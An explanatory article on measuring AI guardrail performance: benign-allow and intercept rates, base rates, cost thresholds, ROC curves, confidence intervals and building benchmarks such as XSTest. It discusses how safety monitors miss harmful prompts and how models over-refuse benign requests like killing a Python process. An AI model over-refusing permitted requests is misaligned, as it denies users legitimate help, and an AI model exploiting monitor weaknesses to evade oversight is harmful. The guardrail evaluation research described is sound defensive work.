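# Testing AI guardrails on held-out benign and high-stakes requests

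## What a guardrail is and what its two success rates measure

A guardrail is a component outside an AI system's main model that checks users' requests or the system's answers and allows or blocks them. Developers also train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is not reliable, so companies add a guardrail, often a smaller AI model that does only this check.

A guardrail can fail by stopping a harmless request or by letting through one it should have caught, so testers need two success rates. The benign-allow rate is the share of harmless test requests that the guardrail lets through. The intercept rate is the share of high-stakes test requests that it stops or passes on for closer review. A request is high-stakes if a wrong decision about it could lead to serious harm. Both definitions leave choices to whoever builds the test, and those choices can change the results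 by several percentage points even if the guardrail stays the same.

### Where a guardrail sits

*SoK* (2025) surveys guardrails against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety measures. It groups guardrails by whether they act before the request reaches the model, while the model is processing it, or after the model has written its answer. It also groups them by technique into fixed rules or patterns, trained statistical classifiers, and language models that judge the text.

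An input guardrail checks the request before the system uses any compute on an answer, but it can examine only the request. An output guardrail checks the answer before the user receives it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a defence for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) in which one language model does both checks. The output check comes last, so it can still block a bad answer after an attack has got past the earlier defences.

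*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, also pairs an input check with an output check. As the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a limit. This matters in a chatbot, where the user reads the answer as it appears, before a check on the finished answer could block it.

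Two separate checks can miss a harmful answer that looks innocent without the request that produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which checks the request first and then keeps checking the answer against it as the answer is written. People invited to attack both systems found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, or roughly half as many per query. Because they found only two in the new system, the difference could be due to chance. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

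### From a score to an action

Most guardrails produce a score and act when it exceeds a threshold, which somebody has to choose. A language model that answers in words can also be made to produce a score. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, gave language models a text with two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and the other low-stakes, and computed a score from the relative probability of the two.

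Developers often choose the threshold based on how many false alarms users will tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues ran their exchange classifier on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set the threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of them.

The simplest action above the threshold is to block the request or the answer. Another is fallback, where the system sends the request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Anthropic does this with many biology requests to its model Claude Fable 5, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A guardrail can also escalate the case to a slower but better judge, either a larger model or a person.

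A classifier that passes flagged conversations to a second check can use a lower threshold than one that refuses them outright. In a later version of their system, Cunningham and colleagues had a small classifier read all the traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one, which could refuse. If the small classifier had refused everything it flagged, about one conversation in ten would have ended in a refusal, too many for a usable product. Instead, each flag only used some computing time, and the user never noticed. The researchers therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of attacks from their internal tests, and applied their limit on false alarms only to the larger classifier.

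One product may combine several of these actions. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes classifiers that block ChatGPT's answers when they break safety rules, and a separate pipeline in which human reviewers read conversations where a user seems to be planning to hurt someone else. ChatGPT also refers suicidal users to crisis lines, but OpenAI trained that behaviour into the model, so it isn't a guardrail in the sense used here. OpenAI admitted in the same post that its classifiers had missed some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

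### The table of decisions

Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has 1,000 benign requests and 300 high-stakes ones. Each request has a reference label, which the testers treat as correct. They run a guardrail on all 1,300 requests and count the results.

| | Allowed | Intercepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign requests | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |
| High-stakes requests | 15 | 285 | 300 |

Each rate is one cell divided by the total of its row.

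| Rate | Calculation | Result | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign-allow rate | 980 / 1,000 | 98% | specificity, true-negative rate |
| False-refusal rate | 20 / 1,000 | 2% | false-positive rate |
| Intercept rate | 285 / 300 | 95% | recall, sensitivity, true-positive rate |
| Missed-intercept rate | 15 / 300 | 5% | false-negative rate |

The older names come from medicine and statistics, where a "positive" is a case that the test flags as having the condition being tested for. A false positive here is a harmless request that set off the guardrail, so a low false-positive rate is good for ordinary users. The two rates in each row always add up to 100%, so only one number per row is independent. Dividing down a column instead gives the share of interceptions that were correct, which is 285 of 305, or 93%. That share depends on how many requests of each kind the testers included, and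 it can be much lower in real traffic, where high-stakes requests are far rarer.

Neither rate is enough to judge a guardrail on its own. A filter that blocks everything intercepts all 300 high-stakes requests but allows none of the 1,000 benign ones, and a filter that blocks nothing does the reverse. Combining the two sets of requests into one accuracy figure doesn't solve the problem. The filter that blocks nothing is right on 1,000 of the 1,300 requests, so its accuracy is 77% even though it intercepts no high-stakes requests.

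A filter that ignores the text can also reach any intercept rate its owner wants to advertise, by stopping each request at random with probability *p*. Its intercept rate will be about *p* and its benign-allow rate about 1 − *p*, so the two add up to about 100% whatever *p* is. The example guardrail's rates add up to 193%, and the excess over 100% shows that it can tell the two kinds of request apart.

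A real guardrail has a milder form of this trade-off. Raising the threshold leaves fewer requests above it, so the benign-allow rate rises or stays the same while the intercept rate falls or stays the same. Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so a published intercept rate should come with the benign-allow rate at the same threshold. McKenzie and colleagues report their results this way. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe (a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity) caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model they compared it with caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone in a system where false alarms directly affect the user. For a first filter that only triggers further analysis, they thought false-positive rates of 20 to 40% could be acceptable, and at those rates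 the probe caught considerably more.

### Harmful and high-stakes are different labels

Many safety benchmarks label requests as harmful or harmless based on what the person wants or what the answer would contain. McKenzie and colleagues labelled by consequences instead. They call an interaction high-stakes if the model's output could have substantial effects in the real world, such as when a general chatbot gives medical or investment advice. One text in their training data, in which nobody intends harm, is a complaint that negligence on a construction site is putting people in danger.

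Whether a request is legitimate does not determine how much is at stake. A request for a nasty limerick about a colleague may break a company's rules, but the stakes are low. A patient who has taken a double dose of heart medicine and asks what to do next is making a legitimate request, and the answer could seriously affect their health. Refusing that patient would be a serious failure, but passing the question to a more careful model or to a person might be right.

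OpenAI has built interception of this kind. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), it announced that it would send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Later that month, Nick Turley, its head of ChatGPT, said that testing had begun and that the system switched models message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Unlike fallback, this routing is meant to give the person a better answer.

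OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a guardrail that involves people as well as automated monitoring. An adult user can name a friend or relative in advance as a contact. If the monitoring detects signs of a serious self-harm risk, a small team of trained reviewers reads the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. The contact receives a short notice, without any transcript, only if the reviewers agree that the risk is serious. A false alarm from the automated stage does less harm here than a wrong refusal, but it still does some, because before any reviewer has read the case, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact.

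Both success rates depend on what the guardrail does when it intercepts a request. Suppose that 60 of the 285 intercepted requests in the example came from people like the frightened patient. If interception means a more careful answer, those 60 are successes and the table is correct as it is. If it means refusal, 60 people with a legitimate question were denied an answer, and their requests belong in the benign row, with the others that the guardrail should have let through. That row then has 1,060 requests, of which 980 passed, and the high-stakes row has 240, of which the guardrail caught 225. The benign-allow rate drops from 98% to 92.5%, the false-refusal rate rises from 2% to 7.5%, and the intercept rate drops from 95% to 93.8%, even though the guardrail's scores and decisions are the same. Anyone who publishes such a benchmark therefore has to state which action it tests, as well as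 which requests count as high-stakes.

### What "held-out" means

A held-out test set contains only items that the developers did not use to train the guardrail or choose its settings, such as its threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the score that exactly 20 of the 1,000 benign requests in the example exceed. The benign-allow rate on those requests is then 98% by construction, so the developer learns very little from it about the rate on new requests.

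The usual remedy is to divide the labelled material into a development set for making choices and a test set for measuring the result. McKenzie and colleagues did this with four of their six evaluation datasets and kept the other two for testing only. They chose among several probe designs by average performance on the development sets, but a design they had passed over scored slightly higher on the test sets. This is the usual pattern, because the option that scores best on the development data has probably been a little lucky there, and that luck doesn't carry over to new data.

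Sharma and colleagues reported that adding their classifiers raised the system's refusal rate on held-out jailbreak attempts from 14% to more than 95%, and its refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Real traffic has no reference labels, so some of the extra refusals may have been correct, and the 0.38-point increase is only a proxy for the rise in false refusals.

### The two jobs of a judge

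Someone has to supply the labels. In this field, a judge is a person or model that does one of two separate jobs.

One job is to label the request, which determines its row in the table. For example, *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model that is given a long written policy and classifies conversations under it. The model gives separate verdicts on the user's intent and on the content, and a conversation counts as a violation if either verdict is positive. Requiring both to be positive would move some conversations into the other row. Researchers check labels like these by measuring how often independent judges agree, commonly with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

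The other job is to read the system's answer and work out whether it refused, which determines the column. A standalone classifier doesn't need this step because its output is the decision, and a program can compare it with the threshold. But when testers send requests to a complete chatbot that combines the guardrail and the model, a refusal may come back as ordinary prose.

Checking only whether an answer is harmful doesn't show whether the model refused. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of how to "kill" a Python process, which is programmers' talk for stopping a program. A correct answer and a mistaken lecture about violence are both harmless, so a harm label can't distinguish them. The paper also tested what happens when every safe answer is counted as a refusal. On a scale where 100 is perfect detection of refusals, Llama-Guard2, an open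 safety classifier, scored 64.1 this way. A plain search for refusal phrases scored 71.0, and the language model GPT-4, when asked about refusal directly, scored 98.1. Answers that complied but included warnings were a particular source of mistakes for an early version of the paper's own classifier.

Some answers neither comply nor refuse. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) used a language model to label 7,376 answers as comply, refuse or ambiguous, and a reply that only asked for missing information counted as ambiguous. The paper's refusal and compliance rates are shares of all answers, including the ambiguous ones, so the two rates for a set of requests can add up to less than 100%. If a chatbot complies with 950 of 1,000 benign requests, refuses 20 and gives an ambiguous reply to 30, its false-refusal rate is 2%, but it complied with only 95% of the requests.

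Testing the whole chatbot also measures something different from testing the guardrail alone, because the model would have refused some of the requests even without the guardrail. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that guardrails do worse on the requests that the model would have answered.

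## What the two rates mean in use: base rates, costs and sample size

On the invented benchmark, where 23% of requests are high-stakes, 93% of the example guardrail's interceptions were correct. Suppose the base rate, the share of requests that are high-stakes, is 1 in 10,000 in real traffic. A million requests then contain 100 high-stakes ones and 999,900 benign ones.

### From the benchmark to a million requests

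If both success rates carry over to real traffic, the guardrail catches 95 of the 100 high-stakes requests. It also stops 19,998 benign requests, or 2% of them. Only 95 of the 20,093 alarms, about 0.5%, are therefore for high-stakes requests.

If the developers cut the false-refusal rate to 0.05% without losing any interceptions, the guardrail stops about 500 benign requests, and 95 of its 595 alarms, or 16%, are correct. Improving the intercept rate barely raises this share. At the old false-refusal rate, only 0.5% of alarms would be correct even if the guardrail caught all 100 high-stakes requests.

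The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. With a base rate *b*, an intercept rate *I* and a false-refusal rate *F*,

share of alarms that are right = *b* × *I* / (*b* × *I* + (1 − *b*) × *F*).

Statisticians call this share precision. For half of the alarms to be correct, *F* has to be slightly smaller than *b*. In the example, *F* would have to be about 0.0095%, or one false refusal in 10,500 benign requests.

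Network intrusion detectors have the same problem. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million audit records a day and has two attempted break-ins, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the detection rate to a more realistic 70% would reduce that only to 58%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such a system.

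The example guardrail lets 979,907 requests through without an alarm, and 5 of them, or about 1 in 196,000, are high-stakes.

A detector's precision depends on the base rate, the share of true cases in the data. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured one detector on three pools of data. In two of them, true cases made up 100% and 82% of the data, and precision averaged 95.5%. In the third, true cases made up 10.5%, and precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that Bayes' theorem predicted from that base rate.

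Nobody knows the base rate of high-stakes requests exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also warns against calculating precision with a benign-allow rate measured on deliberately difficult benign scenarios, because the rate on ordinary traffic may be higher. If the 1,000 benign requests in the example were all harmless questions with alarming wording, the figure of 19,998 wrong stops would probably be an overestimate. The developers would need to estimate the rate separately on ordinary requests.

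### When a request is worth stopping

Whether a guardrail that is wrong in 99.5% of its alarms is useful depends on how much harm each of the two kinds of mistake does. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general rule, which takes only a few lines to derive.

Let *p* be the probability that a particular request is high-stakes. Let C_false be the cost of stopping a benign request and C_miss the cost of letting a high-stakes one through, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Stopping the request is a mistake only if it is benign, so the expected cost of stopping it is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is high-stakes, so the expected cost of allowing it is *p* × C_miss. Stopping is cheaper when

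(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false refusal, the right-hand side is 1/1,000. The guardrail should then stop any request with more than a 0.1% chance of being high-stakes, even though nearly all requests near that threshold are harmless.

The table applies two cost ratios to the million requests, counting each false refusal as one unit.

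| Policy | High-stakes requests missed | Benign requests stopped | Cost if a miss costs 999 | Cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 100 | 0 | 99,900 | 10,000 |
| Example guardrail | 5 | 19,998 | 24,993 | 20,498 |
| Same, with 0.05% false refusals | 5 | 500 | 5,495 | 1,000 |
| Stop everything | 0 | 999,900 | 999,900 | 999,900 |

The example guardrail cuts the total cost by three quarters at the higher ratio, but is worse than having no guardrail at the lower one. It breaks even when a miss costs about 211 times as much as a false refusal, because it stops about 211 benign requests for every high-stakes one it catches.

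A threshold that passes the break-even point can still be too low. The 0.5% precision is an average over all alarms, and requests that only just set off the guardrail are likely to be less dangerous than the average flagged request. If their chance of being high-stakes is below 0.1%, the developers should raise the threshold even at the 999-to-1 ratio.

The rule also needs a real probability, which a guardrail's score often isn't. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting a probability to a new base rate, which is easiest to follow in odds. Suppose a classifier gives correct probabilities on data that is half high-stakes, and gives a request a 90% chance of being high-stakes, or odds of 9 to 1. In the example traffic, the odds before anyone reads the request are 1 to 9,999 rather than 1 to 1, so we divide the classifier's odds by 9,999. The adjusted probability is about 0.09%, so the request should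 pass under the 999-to-1 rule. The adjustment assumes that only the base rate has changed, not the requests within each group. Attackers who change their wording would break that assumption.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. In his example, a published cost table for bank loans charged 1 for rejecting a good customer and 0 for rejecting a bad one, although the bank's cash flow is the same in both cases. A similar mistake is possible with guardrails, because refusing the frightened patient can count as a correct interception and still have a cost. When correct decisions have costs, each cost in the rule becomes the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one.

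The company that runs the guardrail usually decides how much weight to give a miss relative to a false refusal, often without writing it down. It may cap the share of ordinary traffic it is willing to refuse, as Anthropic has done, and the cap implies a view of how many false refusals are worth accepting to prevent one miss. That number may be too low, because false refusals annoy the company's customers, while the victims of a miss may be people who have never used the product.

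Using one ratio for all requests is also a simplification. In Elkan's credit-card example, refusing a legitimate purchase costs the bank $20 and approving a fraudulent one costs it the full amount, so the right threshold depends on the size of the purchase. A guardrail could likewise have a lower threshold for questions about pathogens than for questions about shoplifting.

### How escalation changes the costs

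Escalation makes a false alarm less harmful, because the user only waits for a second check. Suppose this check does a hundredth as much harm as a false refusal and is always right. Escalating is then worthwhile when *p* × 999 exceeds 0.01, or when *p* is above about 1 in 100,000. This threshold is a tenth of the base rate, so checking a request would be worthwhile even without any information from the guardrail.

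The second check also receives a higher share of high-stakes requests. They make up about 0.5% of the 20,093 requests that the example guardrail flags, compared with 0.01% of all traffic. If a second guardrail had the same two rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, about 18% of the requests it flagged would be high-stakes, although the pair would catch only 90% of all high-stakes requests. Real guardrails tend to make mistakes on the same requests, so the gain would probably be smaller.

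If the second check is a person, it becomes less reliable as false alarms accumulate, because people start to ignore alarms that are nearly always false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but he cited research on operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. It suggested that most of them would stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms were false. For the example guardrail, 199 out of 200 alarms are false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies", which set out how to respond to signals. For a chatbot, the obvious way to ease the problem is to put a cheap automated check between the guardrail and the reviewers.

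### Comparing guardrails along the threshold curve

Each threshold setting gives a false-refusal rate and an intercept rate. With false refusals on the horizontal axis and interceptions on the vertical axis, lowering the threshold from its highest setting to its lowest traces a curve from (0, 0), where the guardrail stops nothing, to (1, 1), where it stops everything. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If a guardrail stops requests at random, its curve lies on the diagonal, and a useful guardrail's curve lies above it.

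A single pair of rates for each of two guardrails isn't enough to determine which is better. If one intercepts 95% of high-stakes requests and falsely refuses 2% of benign ones, and the other intercepts 88% and falsely refuses 0.5%, they might be the same guardrail at two thresholds. A fair comparison requires setting both to the same false-refusal rate and measuring which intercepts more high-stakes requests.

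*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) compares monitors that read a model's internal activity with the model's own refusals. Because a monitor can catch more harmful prompts simply by flagging more prompts, the researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many benign prompts as the model refused. Monitors reading the model's state just before its answer then caught 44% of harmful prompts, compared with 32% for the refusals. Part of that gain came from refusals that the researchers' search for set phrases had missed.

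Researchers often summarise the ROC curve by the area under it (AUROC). This equals the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes request gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, and it doesn't depend on the base rate. But it averages over all false-refusal rates, including those too high for any product. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor for AI agents had an AUROC of 0.957 on one dataset, yet caught only 64% of the cases when its false-positive rate was limited to 5%, and 74% when it was limited to 10%. The paper had required at least 80% at both limits.

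The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, to classify text as safe or unsafe, and tested it on nine safety datasets with and without written reasoning before its answer. Reasoning made the model more accurate, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

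This happened because reasoning pushed the model's scores towards 0 or 1 even when it was wrong, so no threshold could separate its worst false alarms from its correct detections. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. The effect isn't universal. On one dataset for a different task, which was to spot made-up claims in answers about Covid, the reasoning model QwQ-32B caught far more with reasoning than without at a 1% false-alarm rate. These models are fairly old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

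Asking a model to state its confidence as a number worked even worse at strict false-positive limits. At a 1% false-positive rate, QwQ-32B without reasoning caught 30.6% of unsafe texts when Chegini and colleagues scored them by the probabilities of its verdict words, and 10.0% when they used its stated confidence. They suspect models state only a few distinct numbers, which leaves few possible thresholds.

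If a threshold is set to give a false-refusal rate of 0.1% on 1,000 benign requests, it depends on the score of a single request. A rate of 1%, a common choice in research papers, would still mean about 10,000 wrong stops in the example traffic. A threshold chosen on development data will also give a somewhat different rate on new data. On requests unlike those in the development data, the monitors in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* had false-positive rates between 1.8% and 3.3% under the 5% limit, and one reached 10.5% under the 10% limit.

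A guardrail's false-positive rate can also change after launch, even if its threshold stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies guardrails that read the activity of a main model which its developers later update. It measures the false-positive rate on the same benign items before and after the update, with the threshold unchanged, and counts the guardrail as damaged if the rate at least doubles or falls by half or more. A large fall counts because a guardrail that flags far fewer benign requests may also be letting dangerous ones through.

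### How accuracy and F1 mislead

The filter that allows everything is 77% accurate on the benchmark and 99.99% accurate in the example traffic. The example guardrail is 98.0% accurate in the same traffic.

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the intercept rate, is a better choice. It equals twice the number of correct interceptions, divided by that doubled number plus the number of wrong interceptions and misses. F1 leaves out benign requests that pass correctly, so a filter that allows everything scores zero. But F1 still depends on the base rate, because precision does.

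Guardrail B is more cautious than the example guardrail, now called A. B stops 1 of the 1,000 benign requests and catches 255 of the 300 high-stakes ones.

| | Guardrail A | Guardrail B |
|---|---|---|
| False-refusal rate | 2% | 0.1% |
| Intercept rate | 95% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the benchmark | 97.3% | 96.5% |
| F1 on the benchmark | 94.2% | 91.7% |
| Accuracy on a half-and-half test set | 96.5% | 92.5% |
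| Accuracy in the example traffic | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| F1 in the example traffic | 0.9% | 14.3% |
| Cost in traffic if a miss costs 999 | 24,993 | 15,985 |

A does better on every test-set summary but worse on every traffic figure. Balanced test sets exaggerate A's advantage because they give a percentage point of false refusals the same weight as a percentage point of misses. In traffic, a percentage point of false refusals is about 10,000 requests, while a percentage point of misses is one request. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), about software that looks for early cancer in the gullet, makes the same criticism of balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates.

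In traffic, A misses 10 fewer high-stakes requests per million than B and stops about 19,000 more benign ones. A is the better choice if one miss does more harm than about 1,900 false refusals, so the traffic figures alone don't show that B is better. F1 in traffic would still be higher for B, because it gives both kinds of mistake the same weight.

Balanced sets are still common because they make good use of a limited number of rare examples. McKenzie and colleagues used them for their activation probes. Their best probe caught 43% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate. At those rates, about 98% of its alarms would be right on a balanced set, but only about 0.4% would be right at a base rate of 1 in 10,000. A balanced test set is fine as long as the two rates are reported separately. *TRACE* (2026), a guardrail benchmark, reports false-positive and false-negative rates alongside F1, so a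 reader can calculate precision at any base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) does this calculation for monitors at base rates meant to match deployment.

### How much a finite test can show

Guardrail B's false-refusal rate of 0.1% comes from one wrongly blocked request in a thousand. Another thousand benign requests could easily have produced no wrong blocks, or four. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the procedure many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true rate.

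The textbook interval is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* for a rate *r* measured on *n* items. For guardrail B's false-refusal rate, the interval runs from −0.1% to 0.3%, although a rate cannot be negative. For a guardrail that made no errors in the test, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that its true error rate is known to be exactly zero.

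The Wilson interval avoids both problems. For *k* successes in *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, it is

(*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)) / (*n* + *z*²).

Guardrail A's benign-allow rate could be between 96.9% and 98.7%, and its intercept rate between 91.9% and 96.9%. In the example traffic, those ranges correspond to about 13,000 to 31,000 wrong stops and 3 to 8 misses. Guardrail B's false-refusal rate could be between 0.02% and 0.56%, so the upper end is about thirty times the lower.

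Researchers disagree about how much the choice of interval matters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook standard error for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small evaluations whose true success rates they knew. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals came close to 95% throughout. Since the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, there is little reason to use the textbook one for guardrails, whose error rates are often close to zero. These formulas don't apply to F1, which isn't a simple average, so Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for it.

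When a test finds no errors, the rule of three estimates how high the true error rate could still be. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent items is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. A guardrail that intercepts all 300 high-stakes requests in the benchmark could therefore still miss about 1% of such requests.

Under the same rule, testers need about 3,000 benign items to show that a false-refusal rate is below 0.1% if the guardrail wrongly refuses none of them. They need about 4,750 if it wrongly refuses one, and about 6,300 if it wrongly refuses two. These figures assume that the testers fix the size of the test in advance and don't keep adding items until they pass.

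A good guardrail can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, the testers should expect an average of 1.5 wrong stops in 3,000 requests and have only a 22% chance of seeing none. To give this guardrail an 80% chance of passing, they would need about 19,500 benign requests and would have to allow up to 12 wrong stops. Showing that at least half of the alarms in the example traffic are right would take about 31,500 benign requests with no wrong stops, even if the intercept rate were known to be 95%.

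### Paraphrases are not independent items

All these sample sizes assume independent items. Having a language model rewrite 300 requests ten ways each would produce 3,000 items, but a guardrail that wrongly stops one version of a request will probably stop several of the others, so the extra versions add less information than new requests would.

Survey statisticians measure the information lost to correlated results with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of versions of each original and ρ is the correlation between results for versions of the same original. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. If ρ is 0, each version is as informative as a new request, and if ρ is 1, ten versions are no more informative than one.

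Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on school maths problems generated from templates. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across draws of problems. With ten problems from each of 10 templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about as wide in both designs, and in the ten-template design they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

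The correlation in Qiu's maths data was about 0.74. If the 300 high-stakes requests in the benchmark were ten versions each of 30 originals, with the same correlation, the design effect would be 7.7 and the 300 requests would give about as much information as 39 independent ones. The interval for the intercept rate would run from about 83% to 99%. Guardrails may respond to paraphrases more or less consistently than a model solves variants of a maths problem, so testers would have to measure the correlation on their own data. The correlation can be much lower. For programming tasks from the same software project, Qiu found a typical value of only about 0.03.

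Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for related questions by adding up how strongly the results in each group move together. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one. But the method needs a reasonable number of groups. In simulations of small tests by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered errors still gave intervals that were too narrow, while a Bayesian model of the groups did well. Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results and widens the interval accordingly, which worked for ordinary success rates. Paraphrases can still show whether a guardrail is sensitive to wording, but the report should give the number of original requests alongside the number of items.

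### Two guardrails on the same requests

Comparing two guardrails on the same benchmark creates a different kind of dependence, which usually makes the estimated difference between them more precise. Suppose guardrail A stops 20 of the 1,000 benign requests and guardrail C stops 10. If the testers had used separate sets of requests, the difference would be 1 percentage point with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 2.1, so it could be due to chance.

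When testers run both guardrails on the same requests, they can compare them by looking only at the disagreements. If all 10 requests that C stopped were among the 20 that A stopped, there are 10 disagreements, and A is wrong in all of them. If the guardrails were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split as uneven as 10 to 0 would happen about once in 500 tests. If the two sets of wrong stops didn't overlap at all, the published rates would still be 2% and 1%, but A would be wrong in 20 disagreements and C in 10, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten.

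McNemar's test compares two guardrails on the same requests by counting the requests that only one of them got right. Miller's version works for scores of any kind. It takes the difference between the two systems' scores on each question and computes the standard error of those differences. This is smaller than the unpaired standard error when the two systems tend to do badly on the same questions. If the questions come in related groups, the standard error also has to be clustered by group. Overall rates aren't enough for any of these calculations, so developers who want others to check a claim that one guardrail beats another have to publish each guardrail's decision on every request.

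## How held-out benign and high-stakes sets are built

A benchmark like the invented one, with 1,000 benign and 300 high-stakes requests, takes seven steps to build and run. The testers write a policy defining which requests belong in each group, collect requests, label them, remove duplicates, and split the rest into a tuning set and a test set. They then choose the guardrail's threshold on the tuning set and run the test set once. Mistakes in the later steps usually make the guardrail look better than it is, because information about the test items reaches the guardrail or its developers before the test.

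### Writing the policy

The testers should label the difficult requests before they see how any guardrail handles them. Otherwise they may be tempted to decide that a request the guardrail missed wasn't high-stakes.

One way to choose categories of dangerous request is to start from the law. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) based the categories in *FORTRESS*, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, on US statutes and international agreements such as the Chemical Weapons Convention. They left out hacking, partly because they saw no objective level of risk that an automated judge could apply. A good score on FORTRESS is therefore not evidence that a guardrail stops requests for help with cyberattacks.

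In their study of activation probes, McKenzie and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-4o decide which situations were high-stakes, telling it to rely on its prior knowledge and not listing what counts. This caused problems with software agents. A request for a stock price looks routine, but it can be high-stakes if the agent supplies real-time data to a trading company. The probe missed many such cases, and a written policy would have had to specify whether they belonged in the high-stakes group.

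### Four kinds of benign request

Testers can draw benign requests from ordinary traffic, or look for borderline requests, specialist questions, and harmless requests that closely resemble high-stakes ones. A guardrail's false-refusal rate will usually differ for each type. The table shows one way the 20 false refusals in the invented benchmark could be divided among these types.

| Kind of benign request | Requests | Wrong stops | False-refusal rate |
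|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Borderline requests | 300 | 12 | 4% |
| Specialist questions | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| Harmless twins | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

The 2% in the last row depends on the mix of requests the testers chose. If nearly all real traffic is ordinary, this guardrail would wrongly stop about 2,000 requests in a million instead of the 20,000 that 2% implies. A report should therefore give the rate for each kind of request.

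Ordinary traffic is the easiest to label. If 1 in 10,000 requests is high-stakes, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, so testers can treat the whole sample as benign. But *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that randomly chosen prompts produce very few refusals, so testers need many of them to find out what a system wrongly refuses.

Specialist questions are hard to label because the labeller needs to know the subject. A toxicology student may ask how a particular poison progresses, and a labeller without that knowledge can't tell whether the answer would help a poisoner. Cui and colleagues got worse labelling results from human workers than from a panel of language models, and attributed the difference to the workers' lack of expertise.

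### XSTest and OR-Bench

For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 borderline benign questions by hand, 25 for each of ten types. Some contain a word with a harmless second meaning, such as "coke" in a question about where to buy a can of it. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or a historical event. The researchers also made small edits to the benign questions, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person", to produce 200 unsafe ones, so that a model that answers everything can't get a perfect score.

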